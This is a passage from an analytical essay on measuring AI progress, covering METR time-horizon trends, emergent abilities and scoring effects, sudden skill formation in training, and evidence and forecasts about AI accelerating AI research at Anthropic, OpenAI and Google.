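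This seriously challenges the use of the benchmark trend as a measure of AI's usefulness, but it is weaker evidence about the shape of progress. Four months is a short period, and employees tend to give better models harder and vaguer work, so success on assigned tasks can stay flat while the models improve. Researchers could avoid the second problem by testing each new model on the same set of real assignments.

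### Is the bend in the models or in the scale?

Even on METR's own tasks, a chart could bend because of how METR converts success into minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so a small improvement could carry a model across that range. The leading models crossed it just when the apparent bend occurred. The table uses METR's January estimates.

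| Models compared | Change in time horizon | Time between releases | Average time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.5 to 5 minutes | 14 months | 27 months |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 5 to 60 minutes | 9 months | 2.6 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 60 to 320 minutes | 9 months | 3.7 months |

The fastest growth lies mostly inside the range that should be easiest to cross, which makes the bend look suspicious. But the bend also appears outside that range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled nearly twice as fast as in METR's long-run trend. The figures for individual models are uncertain, though, and at the bottom of Opus 4.5's 95% interval, the doubling time would be six months.

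Nguyen and Fithian provide a better reason to think the bend is real. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without translating it into human time. After rescaling, those abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR fits its formula to all the tasks together, so one flat stretch has little effect. METR is in effect plotting something close to general success on its tasks, expressed in minutes. The minutes are misleading for models like GPT-4o, but the change of pace remains when ability is measured without them.

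Errors in the human times are an even less likely explanation. ErnestScribbler found that including failed human attempts would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The increase equals at most two months of progress at the current pace, and it is similar for old and new models. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, far too little to turn 89 days into 196. If METR did give its hardest tasks to stronger people, the newest models' horizons would be too short, and the trend would understate progress.

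The choice of tasks matters more than their timing. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131. Estimated time horizons fell for GPT-4 and rose for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. The statistical method matters too. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had raised the newest models' estimated horizons by as much as a quarter, with less effect on older models. Neither revision is large enough to remove the bend, but both show that doubling times can't be estimated very precisely.

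METR's 80% horizons are not an independent check, because they come from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizons (METR, 2026). A model that improves on very hard tasks can even get a lower 80% horizon, because the improvement makes the whole curve less steep.

### Tests that change along with the models

Lewis has a more troubling explanation that could account for the bend in both the ECI and the time horizon. Around 2024, researchers began to rely on harder tests that show larger score gaps between similar models. A steady rise in ability would look faster on those tests.

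If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its score on a test of single steps rises by five percentage points, but its score on a test of 20-step tasks can rise from 12% to 36%. The easiest quarter of METR's task set is mainly tiny software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks. Lewis finds that progress speeds up once models have solved about 25% of the set, which is where the longer tasks begin.

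One odd result supports this account. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some short tasks, and counting those failures as successes lowers its estimated time horizon by about 25%. METR fits one curve to all the tasks, and a perfect record on the short ones makes the curve steeper, so it drops to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length. This shouldn't happen if a single curve described both short and long tasks well.

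The ECI has a related problem. Benchmarks introduced since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. Lewis points out that WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, shows no bend. The mix of subjects also matters at the top of the index. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. With more software tests, Fable 5.1 would probably have led.

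Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and it is stronger against METR's measure than against the ECI. Epoch AI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so adding sharper tests shouldn't by itself make the index rise faster. That correction works only if scores on every benchmark follow the same basic curve, which Lewis doubts, and it doesn't account for the change in subjects. METR's formula has no separate slopes for short and long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's models don't either, so their results can't address this objection.

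Scores on the 2019 ARC puzzles leapt when reasoning models arrived, which is some evidence of acceleration that doesn't depend on new tests. But a benchmark's score can rise suddenly near the middle of its range even if ability grows steadily. A better check would be to run models from 2022 to 2026 on the same long tasks and the same short ones, and see whether the trend bends in each set. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that reasoning models really did speed up progress in mathematics and programming, but the doubling in pace may be partly an effect of the tests.

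### What survives without a unit

Lewis's broader claim, that capability has no meaningful unit, applies to minutes as much as to ECI points. In the estimates Lewis uses, the time horizon was 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability directly, that single update would have been a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

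Some common questions about AI progress therefore have no definite answer, such as whether capability itself grows exponentially or in a straight line, or whether AI became exactly twice as capable in some year. Lewis's argument does not affect forecasts about particular tasks. If public models complete half of METR's 27-hour tasks, a manager can act on that without knowing how much intelligence it represents.

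The order of models also stays the same, and together with release dates it is enough to show how regularly a new model takes the lead. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led the ECI for about a year. In late 2026, a new leader arrived within months, and the three best models in Lee's comparison were within four points of each other.

This change partly reflects competition. OpenAI had a long head start in 2023, whereas several labs now release strong models in quick succession. Lewis notes that a lab could hold back an improvement and release it all at once, or divide it into a hundred small releases, and the rankings would change at completely different speeds. But measured capability also grew slowly during GPT-4's long lead. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o was barely ahead of the original GPT-4 after 14 months, and twelvefold growth followed in the next nine. Those 14 months are the closest thing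 to a plateau between two waves in METR's record of public models since 2023.

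## Do individual skills appear suddenly?

Charts of overall capability can hide sudden changes in single skills, as pretraining loss can. If a test has 1,000 questions that each need a different skill, and a model learns one of these skills every hour, instantly and completely, its score rises by a tenth of a percentage point an hour, which looks smooth. So a steady trend can't show whether individual skills arrive gradually, a question researchers have argued about since 2022.

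### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute, then rose well above chance. The table gives four of them; Gopher is DeepMind's model, and PaLM is Google's.

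| Task | Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| Answering tricky questions truthfully | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 280 billion |
| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

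GPT-3's failure at the task in the last example misled its developers, who suggested that the model's basic design might be the reason. PaLM later succeeded with much more compute and no major change of design.

Wei and colleagues also found that on six of the tasks, the models' loss improved at sizes where their scores did not. They warned that marking only the final answer could make gradual improvement look sudden, but they doubted that this was the full explanation, because some of the tasks only required choosing between options.

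### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of score had produced most of the examples of skills appearing suddenly. If an answer takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^20.

| Accuracy per step (p) | Average steps right, out of 20 | Whole answers right |
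|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

Partial credit would show steady progress down the whole table, while credit only for fully correct answers would show almost nothing until p passed 0.80, and then a jump. Small tests make the jump look sharper. At p = 0.70 the model gets about one answer in 1,250 right, so it would probably score zero on a 200-question test.

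Multiple-choice marking can be just as abrupt. A model gets the mark only if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option. If that probability rises from 26% to 28% while that of the most probable wrong option falls from 27% to 25%, the mark changes from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether skills appear suddenly by giving GPT-3 models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when they marked each answer as simply right or wrong, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities, though this would be weak evidence if most of the tasks used those two scores anyway. Rescoring is better evidence, and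 the sudden gains in Google's LaMDA models disappeared when the researchers rescored them using the probabilities the models gave to each option.

The scoring argument explains the arithmetic results very well, but some other sudden gains remain under continuous scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) scored two sets of exam questions by the probability of the correct answer as well as by accuracy. On both scores, models began to improve only after their pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that performance on MMLU and a test of common sense still rose suddenly under a continuous score.

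### Small gains in accuracy and long tasks

The same arithmetic gives the length of task that a model can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set p^H equal to one half and solve for H, the number of steps a model completes without error half the time:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives about 69 steps at p = 0.99, 138 at 0.995 and 693 at 0.999. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so task lengths can grow exponentially while accuracy per step rises by less and less. A benchmark of short questions would seem to show progress slowing over the same period.

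The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout a task and that one mistake ruins it. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a list of words, each with a number, then naming one word per turn and asking for a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy dropped partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones.

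Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models did not. In a version where a model had to add many numbers in a single reply, DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six without writing out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, could add over 100. A smooth rise in p describes that gain poorly, because it came from a change of method.

Even when p improves smoothly, its effect on users can be sudden. Suppose a clerk charges $10 to process an insurance claim that takes 20 steps. An AI attempt costs $3, including a check of the result, and the clerk redoes the claim if the attempt fails. At p = 0.80 the average cost is $12.90, so the insurer has no use for the AI. At 0.95 it is $9.40, and at 0.99 it is $4.80. The insurer should switch when p passes about 0.94, and so should every other insurer with similar costs. This change would be real however the AI was scored,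 but someone who had tracked p could have predicted it.

### Sudden changes inside a network

Some changes are abrupt in the network itself. The best-studied change involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. An induction head is an attention head that finds the last place where the current token appeared and copies what came after it. If a story has mentioned Ada Lovelace, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely the next time "Ada" appears.

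Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads form during a short window of training, when models also get much better at using earlier text. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with this window. After that window, models were worse at predicting a token that broke an earlier pattern, as expected if they had just learned to copy.

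An induction head depends on a helper head that records which token came before each one. Neither is much use for copying without the other, which helps explain why the skill arrives suddenly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, identify three interacting parts. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for the order in which these parts form in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the helper head had formed but the models could barely copy. By about 2.1 billion, they copied very well. The change took less than 0.4% of the training run, which lasted about 300 billion tokens.

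Timing alone doesn't prove that the heads produce the skill. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested causation more directly. They took attention patterns from a Pythia model that had just learned a task and inserted them into the copy saved just before. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could. This is strong evidence of a real internal change, though the largest model tested had only 410 million parameters and the tasks were narrow, such as continuing a repeated sequence.

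Another kind of sudden change can come long after a network has memorised its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on small sets of mathematical puzzles. Some networks got every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones, then solved new ones perfectly after much more training. The researchers called this grokking.

Language models don't seem to leap ahead in every subject at once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that delayed leaps in performance came at different times for different subjects. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, found similar delays for five kinds of grammatical rule. Because the delays differ, average performance across many subjects could still rise smoothly.

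### How sudden skills add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of scaling laws. They propose that a network learns separate skills, or "quanta", each of which is either present or absent, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. If the share of text that needs the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then the average loss after n skills is roughly

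L = a + c/n^α

where a is the loss that remains when the network has every skill, and c is a constant. This has the same smooth shape as the pretraining laws, although every skill arrives in an instant.

With α = 1, the first skill matters for 61% of the text. After a model learns ten skills, 5.8% of the text still needs a skill it lacks, and after 100 skills only 0.6% does. The 101st skill affects about 0.006% of the text, so learning it would not noticeably change the average, even if the skill were very important to someone who needed it.

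Michaud and colleagues built an artificial test with 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones. Its loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, but its total loss fell smoothly. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) derived the same pattern mathematically for a two-layer network in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*.

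The pattern is less clear in real text. When Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes, they found that loss fell abruptly for some tokens, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that several skills help to predict each of these tokens. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since anyone can explain a gradual improvement by assuming enough small skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also notes that the theory predicts the effect of model size well, but that loss usually falls faster with longer training than the theory predicts.

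### Predicting a skill before it arrives

Pretraining loss is easy to forecast, but it doesn't reliably predict performance on individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18, or 39%, improved predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Small details of the test could also change the result. One test of common sense looked irregular in one study and predictable in another that used a different number of answer choices.

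Better forecasting methods reduce prediction errors. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict other models' accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-curve formula. But that average could still include a few large errors, which are most likely on tasks where accuracy jumps suddenly.

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast skills that small models didn't yet have. Extra training on examples of a task made the skill appear in weaker models than usual, and the more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it to models with no extra training, which see only a few examples in their instructions. In some cases this predicted the threshold for models with four times as much compute, about a year's growth for the largest training runs. However,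 larger models had already passed the four main tests, so the researchers knew the outcomes when they designed the method.

Chance also affects whether a model learns a skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. They still fell into two distinct groups, depending on whether they had learned a general method for addition. The share that had learned one rose gradually with model size.

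If the chance of success rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% across five model sizes, a researcher who trains one model of each size could see a sudden jump at almost any of them. Labs rarely train a large model twice, so some famous thresholds may be partly due to luck. Zhao and colleagues retrained part of a small Qwen model with 80 different seeds, tested it on MMLU, and found the same two groups, even when they scored it by loss. The failed models had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format.

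Looking inside a model can give earlier notice of a new skill than its training loss does. Howe trained 30 tiny transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They learned to copy at different times, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The time at which the helper head formed predicted the order in which they learned almost perfectly, typically 975 steps in advance. Training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps in advance.

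Howe then designed an artificial language in which the helper head was useful for something else. The head formed in ten models that could not learn to copy, and the rule raised a false alarm for all ten. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early sign of copying. So researchers can forecast a skill this way only if they know which parts it needs and what else those parts might do. They know this for induction heads, but the skills that matter most to forecasters are far more complicated.

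### Sudden gains in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also bring sudden gains, because pass-or-fail rewards teach a model nothing until it sometimes succeeds.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a small Qwen model on puzzles in an invented programming language that no model could have seen. At first the model failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary pass-or-fail training did not help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each check that a program passed, which produced a few complete solutions, and switched back to pass-or-fail rewards. For about 450 training steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

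A model can make a leap like this without any sudden change in how fast it learns. Suppose each week of training multiplies the odds of success by 100. A model that starts at 0.01% reaches 1% after one week, 50% after two and 99% after three. The second week would look like a breakthrough, although the odds improved by the same factor every week. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, long plateaus and rapid rises occur when the problems at each level are much harder than those at the last. A lab that added problems of intermediate difficulty might therefore see the skill improve more gradually.

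Models do not always learn hard problems suddenly. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes some problems on which models improve smoothly and others on which they never improve, even though they regularly earn rewards on them.

Many skills that seem new were also there before, but unreliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model could solve each of them within 64 attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so training that raises its success rate from 5% to 90% can look like it has added a skill when it has made an existing one more reliable.

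*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports both effects in a trillion-parameter model. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success rate on a single attempt kept climbing. In Sun's puzzles, reinforcement learning also produced skills that a model had not shown in 128 attempts, but only with a carefully planned sequence of rewards.

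### Sudden skills without new ideas

The 2022 examples of emergent abilities came from training similar models with more compute. People sometimes cite emergent abilities as evidence that AI advances through breakthroughs, but these examples don't support that, because routine scaling can produce a skill that surprises testers without any new idea from researchers. They are compatible with steady refinement, as long as that doesn't mean every skill improves steadily when inputs do.

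The theory of quanta uses the same arithmetic as the overlapping S-curves of research methods, but applies it to thousands of small skills instead of a few large ideas. It is not evidence that the research itself comes in waves, because a model can learn all the skills within a single training run.

DeepSeek's reasoning model and Sun's puzzles are better evidence for waves. In both cases, changing the method brought a large gain on a task where the old method had almost completely failed. But these were artificial tasks, and a method that transforms one narrow skill may improve average performance much less.

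Work that takes many skills will probably still improve gradually, unless a model has all of them except one and then learns the last.

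## Is AI now speeding up AI research?

Long-wave theory and the case for steady refinement both came from studying technologies that contributed very little to the research that improved them. Steam engines couldn't design better steam engines, and although engineers have long used computers to lay out chips, people still had most of the ideas. In both theories, the pace of improvement depends on how many people work on a technology, how much money they have, and what they happen to discover.

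If AI does much of the work of AI research, the pace of progress also depends on how good AI already is. Better models help researchers build still better ones, so progress could keep accelerating without a new paradigm or a bigger budget, which neither theory predicts. For that to happen, AI's help has to grow faster than the difficulty of research, which tends to increase as people use up the easy ideas. Researchers use models of self-reinforcing growth to try to state this condition precisely.

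### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. A small METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

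Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). A company about to sell shares may want its progress to look fast, though Anthropic's chief executive was also urging the industry to slow down. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The fullest summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), also gives the measurement behind this estimate. Since October 2025, scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9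 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this may be lower than 1.9 because Anthropic's earlier results were too low, in which case 1.9 is probably too high, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so the speed-up must come mainly from researchers working with AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would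 prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR judged in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

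METR's access was also limited. It could not freely explore Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety midway through the review. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. None of this suggests bad faith, but the 80% figure is an informed guess, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. It deserves much less confidence than the finding that scores rose faster.

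### One jump or a steeper slope?

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a model family larger than its Opus line. Anthropic put it about 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier best models. Opus 4.7, a later model from the smaller family, was only about one point above that trend. Based on public models alone, one could therefore argue that Anthropic trained a bigger model, got one large gain, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

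On METR's chart, the newer AECI trend rises by about 29 points a year, so the older one must have risen by about 15. The table shows how far above the old trend Anthropic's best model would be in three possible histories. The last one comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), forum notes that include several redrawn versions of METR's chart.

| History | October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
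|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 6 points at Mythos, then the old pace | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A steady 29 points a year from October 2025 | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| A jump of 6 points, then 1.63 times the old pace | 0 | 6 | 11 |

In April, nobody could have told these histories apart. By October, the difference is large, but most of the newest models on the chart are ones Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz reports that including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Their scores rule out a jump with no change of pace afterwards, but not the mixed history, which dprkay found fits the scores quite well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and may be different versions of them, so they add less independent evidence than their number suggests.

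The mixed history seems most plausible. Mythos was a larger model, so it probably brought some one-off gain, and researchers would have needed time to learn to use it. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

Even if progress has sped up, AI helping with research need not be the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running forum thread by a pseudonymous writer, proposed a simpler explanation after METR's report appeared. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have sped up OpenAI first and reached Anthropic a year later. The frontier's pace roughly doubled in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI, while Anthropic's pace didn't roughly double until late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the one from reasoning training, the frontier should now be moving about four times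 as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once.

On that account, Anthropic's acceleration would be an ordinary wave that spread from one lab to another. This fits the weaker result of 1.4 for all developers and the lack of a clear second bend in public models. It fits Anthropic's own history less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had extended thinking in February 2025, so Anthropic would have to have waited longer before training this way at scale. METR also saw internal figures on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. However, dprkay points out that one Anthropic researcher METR quoted preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

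The two explanations predict different trends for 2027. If Anthropic sped up only because reasoning training arrived there late, its pace should stay near the new level and eventually fall. If AI assistance is responsible, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as the models improve, and OpenAI's should rise a second time once its own agents are good enough.

### What a 1.7-fold speed-up requires

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In the group's 10 November update, Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI alone produces a 1.7-fold speed-up. One way to reach that number is to take 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation turns METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.2 to 2.4.

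A 1.7-fold speed-up in progress is much more than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity, because staff supply only part of what produces a better model. Suppose a lab's capability comes equally from training compute and from better methods, and each normally adds two doublings of effective compute a year. AI speeds up the search for better methods but doesn't deliver chips any faster. Suppose also that finding methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments, and that the two matter equally:

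speed of finding methods = √(speed of staff × amount of research compute)

Both quantities on the right are relative to the lab's old trend. In the table, research compute stays on that trend, so its value is 1.

| | Staff work 1.7 times as fast | Progress is 1.7 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of staff | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| Speed of finding methods | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Yearly doublings from methods | 2.6 | 4.8 |
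| Yearly doublings from training compute | 2 | 2 |
| Total, compared with 4 before | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Overall speed-up | 1.15 | 1.7 |

Making staff 1.7 times as fast therefore speeds up progress by only 15%. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, staff would have to work nearly six times as fast. That figure depends on the assumptions, and it falls to about five if researchers' work counts slightly more than compute (0.55 against 0.45).

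Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar steps to estimate that a full doubling of progress would require staff to work about four to nine times as fast at first. By now the figure is perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. Ten times as fast means each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

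Anthropic staff informally estimate that its internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Such estimates are also ambiguous. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what "productivity" might mean there. If it meant the speed of all technical work, a fourfold gain would make progress 1.5 times as fast in the example above.

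The table also assumes that Anthropic didn't give its researchers extra compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks Anthropic had strong reason to do so, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. In the example, if research compute rose to 2.4 times its old trend, staff would need to work only 2.4 times as fast to produce the same progress. Tadepalli calculates that, after accounting for extra compute, AI explains less than half of the acceleration.

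That argument rests on incentives and doesn't establish how much compute Anthropic actually moved to research. AI may also deserve some credit for experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time to run. Still, the distinction matters for forecasting, because a lab can shift only so much compute from training or customers to research, whereas help from better models could keep growing.

### The revised forecasts

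Less than three months before the update, Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts from a model of AI progress. Even the most aggressive version, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had also expected a smaller speed-up, of 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

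The group's main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. Kokotajlo previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

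They extended the recent improvement in models' "research taste", meaning their judgement about which experiments to run, and got July or September 2027 for the milestone. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027, and extending staff estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. For the most elaborate forecast, the group took its existing model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The median date for the milestone in those histories was February 2027.

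The February date deserves little weight. It comes from rare simulations in a model that had just made a large error, and it relies on a speed-up of exactly 1.7, although METR's range extends much lower. The date moved later when the simulations also had to match a milder speed-up of 1.2 in May. The other methods agree better, but several rely on data from the same company, and METR's report influenced the group's revision more than anything else. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, most of these methods would be wrong for the same reason.

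The group was right to revise its dates substantially, though. Its simplest extrapolation assumes only that the recent pace continues, with no further acceleration. A sceptic about feedback could accept that extrapolation and still expect powerful AI considerably sooner than they did in August.

### Results from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how its staff use AI. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments. OpenAI expected overall progress to increase less than the amount of code or the number of experiments, since research has many other bottlenecks, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results.

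A November sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), examined where the agents were still weak. Without help, they finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the software that runs finished models. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

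Naam takes such results as evidence that popular forecasts are badly wrong. Naam compares the same models on benchmarks and on internal work, at 80% success, and finds gaps of 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Comparing the internal figures with the best benchmark trend instead gives larger gaps of 133 and 177 times. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by ratios of 111 and 114.

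Those last gaps shrink a lot when calculated from a measured horizon. They are based on a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which Naam converted from ECI scores, but Kinniment and colleagues measured 27 hours at only 50% success. METR's 80% horizons are typically four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so the measured figure would be about 4.5 to 7 hours at 80% success. That is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is still a large gap but close to the 33-fold gap Naam found by matching models.

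The time horizon also depends on the required success rate. If OpenAI's results follow the same type of curve as METR's, 80% success at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's 27-hour horizon would then be about 12 times as long. OpenAI's success rate falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer, which suggests that many failures have little to do with task length.

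Some assigned tasks may be impossible, an objection Naam also discusses. If 10% were, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier to illustrate METR's formula, that requirement would more than halve the agent's 80% horizon. METR's tasks mostly avoid this problem because people have completed them.

The hours may not be comparable either. OpenAI may measure tasks by how long its own researchers would take. METR's contractors, who were new to the code, took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it. If the same ratio applied at OpenAI, a task that takes its researchers two hours might take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours. That difference alone could explain the remaining gap, although nobody has shown that it does.

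Naam's ratios therefore compare unlike things and can't show how far benchmarks overstate AI's ability. The failures in OpenAI's own work are harder to dismiss, and they show that people can't simply hand AI a research project and trust the result. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so Naam's figures can't show whether it is different. Naam calls that secrecy irresponsible, given the company's claims about its own acceleration.

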